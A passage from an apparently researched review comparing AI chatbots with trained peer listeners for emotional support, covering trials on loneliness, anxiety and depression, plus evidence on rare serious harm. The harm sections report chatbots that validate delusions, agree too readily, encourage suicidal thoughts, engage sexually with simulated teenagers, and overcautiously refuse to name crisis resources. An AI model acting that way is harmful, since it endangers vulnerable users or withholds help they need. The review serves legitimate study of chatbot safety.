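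The evidence for this shrinkage is limited. The student meta-analysis separated out two comparisons of MYLO, a program that asks questions to help people think through a problem, with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turns many of the user's statements back into questions. MYLO had no reliable advantage for depression. The estimate favoured ELIZA by 0.17, with an interval from 0.58 in MYLO's favour to 0.91 in ELIZA's. Both groups typed about their problems to a program that replied, and if that activity produces most of the benefit, a better program can add little.

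The wider evidence is mixed on whether effects shrink against more active comparators. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between trials that used waiting lists, information or more active comparators, though they had few trials of some of these types. In the trial of Nancy, the gap was larger against the e-book than against the waiting list, the opposite of what one would expect. Guingrich and Graziano found no effect when they compared Replika with word games, which fits the idea of shrinkage but would also fit a companion that does nothing for loneliness, whatever it is compared with.

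Comparisons with a waiting list are also becoming harder to interpret, because people on the list can use ChatGPT. The Czech researchers told their questionnaire group not to use a chatbot for psychological help during the three weeks, but could not enforce this. If many people in such a group use one anyway, the trial will understate the effect of chatbots. If they comply, the trial compares the chatbot with going without one, which fewer distressed people now do.

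## Trials that assign people to a chatbot or to a human

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a chatbot or to a trained listener on a peer-support platform. Existing trials compare chatbots with strangers, fellow students, nurses, student counsellors and group therapists. In one of the two most informative trials, a therapeutic chatbot reduced anxiety more than group therapy did. In the other, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, but texting a supportive chatbot did not.

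### Five minutes with a stranger

In the shortest comparison, Shi and colleagues asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human. They then randomly assigned each person to talk for five minutes with one or the other, and participants knew which. The AI was GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6, and the human was another participant with no training. Both were instructed to be supportive and empathetic throughout.

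The analysis covers 944 people. Among those who had asked for an AI, empathy ratings were about 0.5 standard deviations higher for the AI than for the human, and satisfaction was about 0.75 higher (both figures calculated from the published test statistics). Among those who had asked for a human, empathy ratings did not differ significantly, but satisfaction was still about 0.3 standard deviations higher with the AI.

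The comparison may make the human partners look better than they were. Among other exclusions, Shi and colleagues left out conversations in which either partner sent fewer than three messages. The analysis omitted about 22% of the conversations with humans and 11% of those with an AI. If slow or silent strangers account for the difference, being matched with a random person was a worse experience than the ratings suggest.

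About two-thirds of these participants asked for the AI, whereas most people in the experiments by Wenger and colleagues had asked for a human. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people think more about being judged. The human partners turned out to be far less judgemental than participants had feared, but people who had asked for a human received less emotional support than they had expected. Listener courses are meant to prevent that disappointment, so these untrained strangers are a poor guide to how 7 Cups volunteers would have done.

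### Two weeks with a fellow student

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the university. The trial was long enough to look for changes in how people felt that lasted beyond a single conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks. Some texted another randomly chosen first-semester student, and others texted Sam, a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence about their day. Everyone filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15, and answered a short survey every day.

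Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small general model, with instructions to listen actively, show empathy and help the student settle in. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that Sam also had a memory, so it could bring up a barbecue the student had mentioned three days earlier. The human pairs could talk about whatever they liked. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, students sent eight to ten messages a day in both kinds of chat.

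| Result | Fellow student | Sam | Diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Down about 9% | Down about 2% | Down about 2% |
| Perceived isolation | Fell | No improvement | – |
| Positive mood | Rose | No improvement | – |
| Negative mood | Lower than with the diary | Lower than with the diary | – |
| Carried on in the following week | 33% of pairs | 14% | 3% |

The loneliness figures come from 404 Media, and the last row comes from Li's interview with Hepburn. In a summary for the newsletter BrainPost, Metko reports the fall in negative mood for both chat groups.

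The size of the human advantage is uncertain. Students with a human partner ended up significantly less lonely than the diary group and Sam's users did not, but that alone does not show that a fellow student works better than Sam. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 99 students, and the difference between any two groups is uncertain by roughly 0.28 standard deviations either way. Adjusting for starting scores would narrow that range. But students in pairs provide less information than the same number of separate students would, because two people in the same chat probably had similar experiences. The trial could also have missed a small effect of Sam on loneliness.

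The difference in how many people continued is also less striking than it looks, because either student in a human pair can restart the conversation. If each student had a 14% chance of writing again, as Sam's users did, about 26% of pairs would have continued. About a third of the students with a human partner swapped contact details, which is better evidence of new friendships.

### Better mood, unchanged loneliness

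Sam made students feel less bad on the day, but they were no less lonely after two weeks. Li compares Sam to a painkiller, which removes a symptom for a while.

This distinction may explain why other research has found better results for chatbots. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, and more than journaling or watching YouTube. The 2024 paper proposed that companions help mainly by making people feel heard. Feeling heard could ease loneliness for an evening, but someone who closes the app may still have nobody to eat lunch with. The UCLA scale asks about being left out and lacking companionship, and a new acquaintance on campus can change a person's answers without offering much emotional support.

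Negative mood is arguably the more relevant result for a peer-support platform, where volunteers stay anonymous and people often want relief the same night. On that measure, Sam did better than the diary and apparently about as well as the student partners. But the diary was only a slightly tougher comparison than a waiting list, since one sentence gives people little chance to unburden themselves.

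Even if a chatbot brings relief, it could do harm by replacing human company. Dunigan Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People whose chatbot use rose tended to be slightly lonelier later, and people who became lonelier tended to use chatbots more later. Folk told 404 Media that he would not call this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause both. The researchers did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so the survey is weaker evidence about cause than the trial, in which Sam's users ended up no lonelier than the diary group.

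Using the month-long ChatGPT experiment with 981 people, Shi and colleagues found that daily conversations shifted people's stated preference for confidants away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. This doesn't mean that people saw less of their friends.

### How far the student result carries

The student partners were untrained, but they had advantages over a 7 Cups listener. They were the same age, on the same campus and going through the same change. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that each pair had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting. That meeting may have created some trust, and it meant that the student could recognise their partner on campus. Li warns against concluding that any human would have done as well.

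Most of the students were not very lonely, which limited how much they could improve. They were also surrounded by possible friends. Dunn suggests that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. The Texas telephone trial shows that human contact can help such people, but it had no chatbot for comparison.

Sam's model is old and was never among the most capable, so a newer one might do better, but more empathy may not help. When the researchers had a GPT model rate the empathy in about 2,000 daily conversations, Sam scored substantially higher than the human partners. The GPT model may have favoured a style close to its own, but raters in other studies have also preferred chatbots' wording. A newer model would have to improve on something other than warmth, such as humour, curiosity or suggesting going out at the right time.

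### Whether people need to give support

The researchers' explanation is that Sam's users had nobody to care for. Friends take turns confiding in and comforting each other, and comforting someone makes people feel that they matter. In their conversations, students expressed less empathy to Sam than to one another, which fits this explanation.

But the trial did not vary how much support students gave. They may have shown Sam little empathy simply because a chatbot has no bad days, without this affecting their loneliness. Other features of human contact could also explain the result. A fellow student who is also homesick shows them that the feeling is normal and can introduce them to other people. In Fortune (2026), the psychologist Nicholas Epley argues that a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person. That could matter even to someone who gives no support in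 return.

These explanations lead to different predictions for trained listeners. Courses teach volunteers to keep attention on the user, so someone who writes to 7 Cups has almost as little chance to give support as Sam's users had. If giving support is essential, listeners should do little to reduce users' loneliness, and the volunteers would benefit most. If being known by a person matters most, listeners should do better than chatbots, especially for users who return to the same listener.

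The Texas trial counts against the idea that giving support is essential. Its callers were there to listen, yet the older people they phoned became less lonely on the UCLA scale. The trial isn't decisive, because some of those people may also have given support by asking after their young caller or offering advice. A direct test would randomly assign lonely people to receive support from a peer, give it, or take turns. Koko's users already give and receive support, so a platform like it could run this experiment.

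### Twelve weeks with Kai or a therapy group

The largest trial with a human comparison favoured the chatbot. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to the chatbot Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*). *Attachment, loneliness, and social support* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results for 977 students, apparently from the same trial, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The table gives average scores from the second paper.

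| Measure (higher is worse) | Kai, before → after | Group therapy, before → after | Waiting list, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 7.2 → 6.3 | 7.5 → 8.7 | 7.5 → 8.7 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 7.6 → 6.7 | 8.2 → 7.9 | 7.9 → 8.9 |
| Trauma symptoms (short PCL-5) | 4.3 → 3.5 | 4.4 → 3.8 | 4.6 → 4.0 |

In the analysis of 995 students, the change in anxiety was 2.2 points better with Kai than with group therapy (95% interval 1.7 to 2.7), an effect size of about 0.45. Anxiety rose on average in the therapy groups, which accounts for more than half of this gap, and fell by less than a point among Kai's users. Shoshani said in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) that the trial took place during prolonged national stress. Kai may therefore have done more to keep students from getting worse than to make them better.

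The result for depression is less dramatic but more useful, because group therapy was effective, lowering PHQ-9 scores by 1.25 points relative to the waiting list. Scores in the Kai group were a further 0.65 points lower (0.01 to 1.30), but this difference did not meet the researchers' stricter threshold for significance. The whole interval favors Kai, so Kai is unlikely to have been worse than group therapy for depression at 12 weeks. Trauma symptoms fell slightly in all three groups, with no difference between them.

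Shoshani works for Kai's maker, but an assistant with no ties to the company randomly assigned the students, and the analysts did not know who was in which group. The fuller report describes the trial as preregistered but gives a registration date of 12 May 2025, a month after data collection began. Students also knew which support they were getting and rated their own symptoms, so disappointment at not getting the app could have raised symptom scores in the other groups.

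Even taken at face value, the trial provides little evidence about listeners, because its human arm was group therapy. Users spent an average of 82 minutes a week on Kai. Students in the therapy arm attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 90-minute sessions, or about 77 minutes a week. But about 20 students shared each session with one psychologist, so an equal split of the time would have given each of them four and a half minutes to talk. A listener talks with one person at a time, usually on the day they ask, and lets them choose the subject, whereas the group met on a fixed day and worked through exercises in managing thoughts, relaxation and mindfulness.

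Kai, too, did more than listen. It combined open conversation with exercises, morning and evening routines and a journal, and clinicians reviewed messages that suggested danger. The trial's two arms differed in availability, privacy and personal attention, as well as in whether a human or a chatbot replied.

The lonelier students gained most from Kai. Its effect on anxiety was about 2.9 points among those with high loneliness scores and 1.1 among those with low ones, and the lonelier students spent about twice as long using it. This does not contradict the UBC trial, because a chatbot could reduce lonely people's anxiety without making them less lonely. Shoshani and colleagues used loneliness to predict who would benefit and did not report whether it fell.

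### Nurses, clinicians and student counsellors

Three smaller trials used helpers with more training than a volunteer. Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with nurses on a hotline, but their trial barely tested emotional support. The participants were parents in Hong Kong recruited through school principals, and the chatbot drew on information about COVID-19 vaccination and government rules. Parents filled in the questionnaires right after the contact, or later if they needed reminding. PHQ-9 scores fell by 1.5 points with the chatbot and 0.7 with the nurses. Such an immediate fall may mean only that people felt better when they answered.

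*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot was non-inferior to a clinician-led group using cognitive behavioural therapy. The review gives no effect size and notes that the trial reported no significance testing. Without a confidence interval and a non-inferiority margin, "non-inferior" means little more than that the average results looked similar.

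Huang and colleagues tested student counsellors, who are the closest of the three to volunteers. The researchers presented both the counsellors and the chatbot as AI, which helps to isolate the effect of what the counsellor writes. But both followed the same guidelines for cognitive behavioural therapy, so the trial tests the delivery of a therapy rather than open listening.

| Trial | Human helper | Helper's training | Chatbot | Outcome | Duration | Result |
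|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Another participant | None | GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6 | Ratings of the conversation | Five minutes | Chatbot ahead, mainly among those who had asked for it |
| UBC | Fellow student | None | Sam (GPT-4o mini) | Loneliness and mood | Two weeks | Only the student pairs became less lonely; negative mood was lower with either than with a diary |
| Shoshani and colleagues | Psychologist with about 20 students | Professional | Kai | Anxiety, depression, trauma symptoms | 12 weeks, then three months' follow-up | Kai ahead on anxiety, at least level on depression, no difference on trauma |
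| Woebot trial | Clinician with a group | Professional | Woebot | Depression | Four weeks | Described as non-inferior, without a significance test |
| Chen and colleagues | Nurse on a hotline | Nursing | Health information chatbot | Anxiety and depression | Straight after contact | No significant difference, uneven dropout |
| Huang and colleagues | Student counsellor | Trained, with therapy guidelines | GPT-3.5 with the same guidelines | Anxiety | Two scheduled hours a week | Too small to show that the two were equally good |

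None of these helpers was a volunteer offering open, one-to-one listening after a short course.

### The missing trial

A trial that filled this gap would take place on a working platform such as 7 Cups and enrol adults with mild or moderate distress when they ask for help. Each person would first say whether they preferred a human or a chatbot, so that researchers could test whether getting their preference affects the results. The platform would then randomly assign them to write to trained listeners, a chatbot or a private diary that sends no replies for four weeks. Everyone would know which group they were in, and the diary group would get access to listeners afterwards.

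The chatbot would follow instructions based on the listeners' training course and use the same version of its model throughout. As in real life, the chatbot would be available at all hours, and listeners would be available whenever they were online. Recording waiting times would help show how much of any difference between the groups came from availability. The analysis would include everyone assigned, even those who left before a listener answered.

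Participants would rate their mood before and after each chat, then complete the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a loneliness scale at four weeks and three months. The trial would measure both mood and loneliness because Sam appeared to improve mood but not loneliness. Comparison with the diary group would show whether listeners and chatbots help more than regular writing does.

Such a trial would have to be large. If listeners have an effect size of about 0.3 and the margin is half of that, the usual calculation gives about 697 people each for the listener and chatbot groups. Some volunteers are better than others, which adds uncertainty. Suppose each volunteer supports ten participants and differences between volunteers account for 5% of the variation in scores (both figures are invented). Each group would then need about 850 people, or about 1,220 if 30% fail to answer the final questionnaire.

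Recruitment should be feasible, since Koko's experiment with source labels included 1,284 new users in one month. Keeping participants is harder, as the fully automated English trial of Big White Wall showed. Researchers could phone participants who miss a questionnaire. They could also pay participants for answering questions but not for using the service, so that payment does not inflate use.

A platform reluctant to divert users from its listeners could start by running a trial only when every listener is busy. It could randomly offer new arrivals either a chatbot immediately or a place in the queue, then ask both groups how they feel an hour later and again the next day. This would show whether offering a chatbot is better than making people wait, but not whether a chatbot matches a listener in conversation.

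## Rare but serious harm from chatbots and from listeners

Nobody appears to have published figures comparing how often people come to serious harm after talking to chatbots and after talking to trained listeners. The sixth premise of the argument for parity, that serious harm is no more frequent with chatbots, is therefore untested. Both services have documented failures. Some chatbots encourage users' suicidal thoughts or delusions, and 7 Cups has exposed users to abuse and, in at least one case, a teenager to a sexual predator.

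### Why trials miss rare harm

Average scores can improve while a few people get much worse. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, and 990 of them improve by two PHQ-9 points while ten deteriorate by eight. The average improvement is still 1.9 points. If everyone who talked to a listener improved by two points, a trial would need about 39,200 people per group to detect the 0.1-point difference in averages.

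Counting the people who come to harm is more efficient, but still takes large numbers. If each user has a probability p of serious harm, the chance that all n users escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a trial of n people records no harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If none of the 300 people in a trial comes to harm, the true rate could still be 1 in 100, which would mean 1,000 harmed people on a service with 100,000 users. The study of 20 mothers on 7 Cups reported no unsafe chats, but a sample that small cannot rule out a rate of about one in seven.

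Comparing two services is even harder. If 1 in 10,000 users of one service and 2 in 10,000 users of the other came to serious harm, a study would need about 235,000 users of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trials also tend to exclude the people most at risk, as the English trial of Big White Wall did.

Companies have enough users to measure rare events, but their published figures count people in danger, whether or not the chatbot made things worse. OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, 2026). NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that more than a million people a week discuss suicide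 or self-harm with ChatGPT. In a random sample of 300 users, however, an average of less than one person would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent that week.

Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 UK adults, 37% of whom had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of these users, 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. People cannot easily tell what would have happened without the chatbot, so these figures are not reliable counts of benefit or harm. A platform could ask people who had used listeners the same questions.

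### How chatbots reply to people in danger

Researchers cannot ethically endanger people to test a chatbot, so they mostly use invented users. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six suicidal people, from a teenager to an elderly widow. It held 960 conversations with chatbots as the public uses them. The person had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and a specific plan in the other half. A second language model counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs, discouraging professional care or helping with the plan.

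Claude Sonnet 5 behaved harmfully five or more times in 10.0% of its conversations, GPT-5.5 in 16.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.8%. The rate was 76.7% for Replika, 82.5% for Grok 4.3 and between 85.0% and 92.5% for three characters on Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to chatbot characters. A character presented as a therapist was the worst of the three.

Grok recognised the crisis in 85.0% of its conversations, but its replies were often harmful anyway. Once the person had a plan, Grok's harmful replies became more common, while the share of GPT-5.5's conversations containing at least five harmful behaviours fell from 23.3% to 10.0%.

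Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but the published checks did not compare the judge model's counts with human readings of the conversations. The judge was also an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured GPT-5.5. These problems could change the ranking of the better chatbots, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 90%.

People do not always state their distress so plainly. Peart and colleagues wrote a 21-message conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The signs appeared either all in the last message or one at a time across the conversation. Two community mental health support workers decided how strong a response each situation needed, from gently suggesting support to putting the task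 aside to deal with the danger first.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 did well when a simulated user openly discussed suicide but rarely met the support workers' standard when the signs were scattered. The workers hardly lowered that standard for scattered signs. However, the workers already knew what each conversation contained, so this does not show that they, or a volunteer with an hour's training, would notice the signs in a live chat.

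The test may also make the models look worse than the products built on them. Peart and colleagues ran the models without the instructions and safety filters that companies add. They also scored only the last reply, so a model got no credit if, ten messages earlier, it had suggested seeing a doctor.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on excerpts from the chatbot conversations of 18 people who said chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, and scored the models' replies. The original chatbots had shown delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 86.2% of the replies scored for it. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6% and Grok 4.20, without its reasoning mode, in about 70%.

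Some of this improvement comes from how the excerpts were selected. Moore and colleagues chose excerpts in which a chatbot had behaved badly, so even the same model was likely to do better the second time. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when they ran it again on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50.3%. GPT-5.4's rate is still far below that, which suggests real progress.

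Replies got worse in longer conversations. When the researchers included another 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A five-minute or even a 20-message test may therefore miss the failures that matter most to someone who confides in a chatbot every night.

Chatbots can also miss a suicide risk when it is part of a delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that several smaller open models offered help when a user disclosed self-harm in an ordinary conversation, but validated the same disclosure when it was part of a delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never made this mistake. *K-Bench* (2026), a clinical test of high-risk conversations, found that leading models assessed several risks consistently, while weaker ones persistently failed to explore them.

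Programs made for mental health are not automatically safer. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of studies from 2021 to 2025, reports that none of 29 commercial apps gave an adequate response to a crisis, although chatbots built around clinical methods did better. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* rated Wysa, the chatbot tested on people waiting for NHS therapy, an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers. Researchers posing as 13-year-olds found that it took part in sexual games with them and celebrated behaviours typical of eating disorders.

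### Over-agreement and dependence

A chatbot can do harm just by agreeing too readily. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. One cause may be training on human ratings, which Li and colleagues note can increase both supportive language and deference.

The danger of a chatbot's replies depends on the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* tested nine chatbots, the newest from 2025, in 810 simulated conversations. Replies were most worrying when ordinary support reinforced the user's particular problem, and they worsened as conversations went on. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the results don't measure how often such replies occur in real life.

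In a hypothetical example, a woman who fears abandonment asks a chatbot whether her boyfriend's silence means he is leaving. It says he is probably busy, and she feels better for ten minutes, then asks again. Each answer is kind and reasonable, but by midnight she has asked 30 times and is less able to bear uncertainty than before. A human listener might reassure her too, since training courses teach listeners to validate feelings, but would eventually get tired, notice the pattern or log off.

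A chatbot's agreement may also draw people back to it. Peart and colleagues describe a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults in which people assigned a deliberately flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. This preference becomes harmful dependence only if people lose something by acting on it, such as sleep, friends or treatment.

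Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found that more chatbot use predicted greater emotional isolation later, and greater isolation predicted more chatbot use later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but those who used chatbots more did not go on to feel significantly less connected. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that the broader measure reflects a more stable self-image, which she would expect to change less. Alternatively, the link with isolation may be fragile, because it rests on a single question and an exploratory analysis.

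A rise in chatbot use before a rise in loneliness does not prove that one caused the other. Suppose a man's marriage starts to fail in January. He begins confiding in a chatbot in March, moves out in May and is lonelier by July. The failing marriage caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness. Folk and Dunn themselves urge caution about drawing strong conclusions.

Experiments deal with that problem, but their results are mixed. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect of Replika on loneliness, and the month-long ChatGPT experiment with 981 people had no group without a chatbot. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggests that talking to a chatbot can leave people lonelier.

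The French and Replika results could both be right. An experiment on 12,000 people split into two equal groups could detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, which is far too small for a study of 183 people to find. An effect that small would hardly matter to most users, but it could be the average of no effect on many people and a large effect on a few.

Chatbots can also help people talk to one another. In another of Dunn's experiments, described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with a chatbot were more likely to have the conversation than those who used a chatbot for something unrelated.

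### What companies do to prevent harm

AI companies train models to recognise distress and suggest human help, and add safety filters to their products. Their own tests show large gains. Peart and colleagues report that GPT-5's compliance with OpenAI's rules on delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Newer models also mostly do better in independent tests, but the results for scattered signs show that scores depend heavily on how openly the test user speaks.

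OpenAI has gone further with Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature introduced in May 2026. Users provide the details of someone they trust, and ChatGPT can contact that person if the user is in distress. This could bring in someone who knows the user and can visit in person, unlike an anonymous volunteer.

The feature can help only people who set it up. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the feature is difficult to locate and that someone in crisis may struggle to set it up. The most isolated users may have nobody to name, and others may have chosen a chatbot so that nobody would find out. OpenAI does not appear to have published evidence that the feature prevents harm.

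False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both figures are invented). Among 100,000 users, OpenAI's estimate implies that 150 show such signs each week. The detector would flag 135 of them, along with almost 1,000 others, so only about one alert in eight would be correct. A company can reduce false alarms by reacting only to explicit statements, but it will then miss more of the people who reveal their distress gradually.

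Role-play can make chatbots less likely to suggest professional help. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 840 messages, most of which disclosed symptoms of depression or anxiety. Its standards came from mental health first aid, which teaches people without clinical training to support others. The models suggested professional help much more often for a mild symptom than for none, but not consistently more often as symptoms became more severe. Telling a model to play a fictional character substantially reduced referrals, which may partly explain why companion apps do badly in a crisis.

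More specific instructions seem to help. In *Lost in Delusion*, models confirmed delusions less often when told to check for a delusion and how to respond to one, although this did not fully restore their response to self-harm. Telling them to assess distress did not stop them from confirming delusions. These experiments measured replies, so they don't show whether fewer people come to harm.

Peart and colleagues explain that California and New York require makers of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Neither law covers distress that users reveal only indirectly, such as through passing remarks about not eating, not sleeping and missing classes.

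### Misconduct and moderation on listener platforms

People who talk to a human, unlike those who talk to a chatbot, risk meeting someone who is looking for a victim. Mashable's *7 Cups teen safety* (2024) describes how a 42-year-old man posed as a 15-year-old boy on 7 Cups in 2018 and met a 14-year-old girl. He persuaded her to move to other apps and send him explicit photographs, and he later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. He was not one of the adults whom 7 Cups had approved to talk to teenagers.

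Six years later, a reporter could still join the teenage community immediately with a false name and birth date. 7 Cups did not check teenagers' ages, identities or parental permission. Approved adults had to provide identification, speak to a moderator by video and pass a background check, but people familiar with the process told Mashable that the company had sometimes relied on free internet searches. These checks also do not stop an adult who signs up as a child.

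Several current and former staff members and volunteers at 7 Cups had long worried about safety. Two showed Mashable reporters screenshots as evidence that adult listeners had preyed on teenagers, but the reporters could not confirm the accounts with the alleged victims because users are anonymous. Glen Moriarty, the founder, called the claims inaccurate and said that 7 Cups had received only ten requests from law enforcement since it began in 2013. The number of such requests is a poor measure of harm because children often do not report abuse.

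Adults face abuse too. Mashable found that bullies had told users to kill themselves and that listeners sometimes received unwanted sexual messages. 7 Cups uses software to block such language before anyone reads it and has tools for reporting and blocking people. Volunteers did much of the remaining work, including assessing users' complaints. The company did not publicly name a head of safety, and Moriarty said the whole team shared responsibility for safety.

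Safety concerns also helped end a contract with a California state agency in 2019. The settlement had a confidentiality clause, which Mashable got around with a public records request. In Mashable's *California paid millions to access a mental health app*, Matt Mishkind, a researcher not involved in the project, warns that hiding such problems can cause further harm because future users never learn of the risks.

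The weak checks have a commercial cause. In *How a Mashable senior reporter exposed hidden dangers* (Blum, 2024), Rebecca Ruiz, who led the investigation, says that platforms need many users to attract employers and insurers, and that verification discourages people from joining. She created so many fake accounts on 7 Cups that she lost count, but could not do the same on most competitors, which charge for access. Free, anonymous support is therefore easier to reach both for people in distress and for those who want to exploit them.

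This evidence is from 2024 or earlier, and 7 Cups may have tightened its checks since. During the investigation, Moriarty promised several changes, including telling parents when an adult had tried to contact their child. Investigators look for failures, so their findings can establish that failures happened but not how common they are.

Well-meaning listeners can also fail. The supporters in the Singapore study missed signs of distress, and *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) describes wide variation in how much Crisis Text Line volunteers are likely to improve with experience. One former 7 Cups volunteer told Mashable, "You get no money, you get no protection, you get nothing." High demands and abusive messages could plausibly cause burnout, but Mashable's investigation did not measure burnout. Chatbots cannot burn out, but their safeguards may weaken during long conversations.

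### When someone mentions suicide

When someone is in crisis, a 7 Cups listener must send a set message and leave the chat, whereas a chatbot can give the number of a crisis line and keep talking. The rule protects volunteers from a task they aren't trained for, and should prevent the harmful encouragement that the worst chatbots have given. But the listener may be the first person they have told, and then leaves. On platforms with trained moderators, such as Togetherall and Supportiv, a moderator can take over.

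Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking to a user who may be suicidal. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk accumulated. Judd counts this as a failure because users may feel dismissed or abandoned. By that standard, the 7 Cups rule is also a failure. Another study, cited by Peart and colleagues, raises the opposite concern, reporting that 14% of chatbots' replies encouraged a suicidal user to keep talking to them.

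Both could be right, since continuing the chat may help someone who is waiting for a crisis line to answer, but may do harm if it replaces the call. Even specialists have no agreed standard. In another study that Peart and colleagues describe, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, partly because some prioritized safety and others prioritized keeping the person engaged.

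Too much caution can also leave people without help. In a 2025 comparison described in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), ChatGPT refused to name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, yet both ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions about the lethality of suicide methods. Those models are old, but the example shows why counting refusals is a poor test of safety.

Professionals miss crises as well. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. The analysis left out the many people judged to be at low risk who survived, so it does not show how often such judgements are wrong. It does show that a chatbot's failure to predict a suicide is not in itself evidence that a human would have done better.

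The closest available comparison of error rates is between language models and therapists. In an earlier experiment that Peart and colleagues describe, language models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of short descriptions of mental health symptoms, on average, compared with 7% for 16 therapists. The models were older and the therapists had far more training than a 7 Cups listener, so the gap is weak evidence of how current chatbots compare with volunteers.

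The available counts cannot fill this gap because they measure different things. OpenAI counts users who show signs of danger, 7 Cups counts police requests, and researchers testing chatbots count bad replies to invented people. The two services also fail differently. A predator can severely harm one child, while a flaw in a popular model can affect thousands of conversations on the same day. The company can, however, correct that flaw for everyone at once.

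Researchers could start by comparing how listeners and chatbots respond to signs of danger. Volunteer listeners who had agreed to occasional test chats could answer the same scripted messages as the chatbots, without knowing which chats were tests. Raters who did not know whether a reply came from a listener or a chatbot would judge whether it acknowledged the signs, asked about them and suggested suitable help. With 400 chats of each kind, the margin of error for the difference in the share of adequate replies would be at most about plus or minus seven percentage points. Measuring harm itself would require both services to follow hundreds of thousands of users, including those who stop replying, and apply the same definition of harm.

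## Listeners who write with AI help

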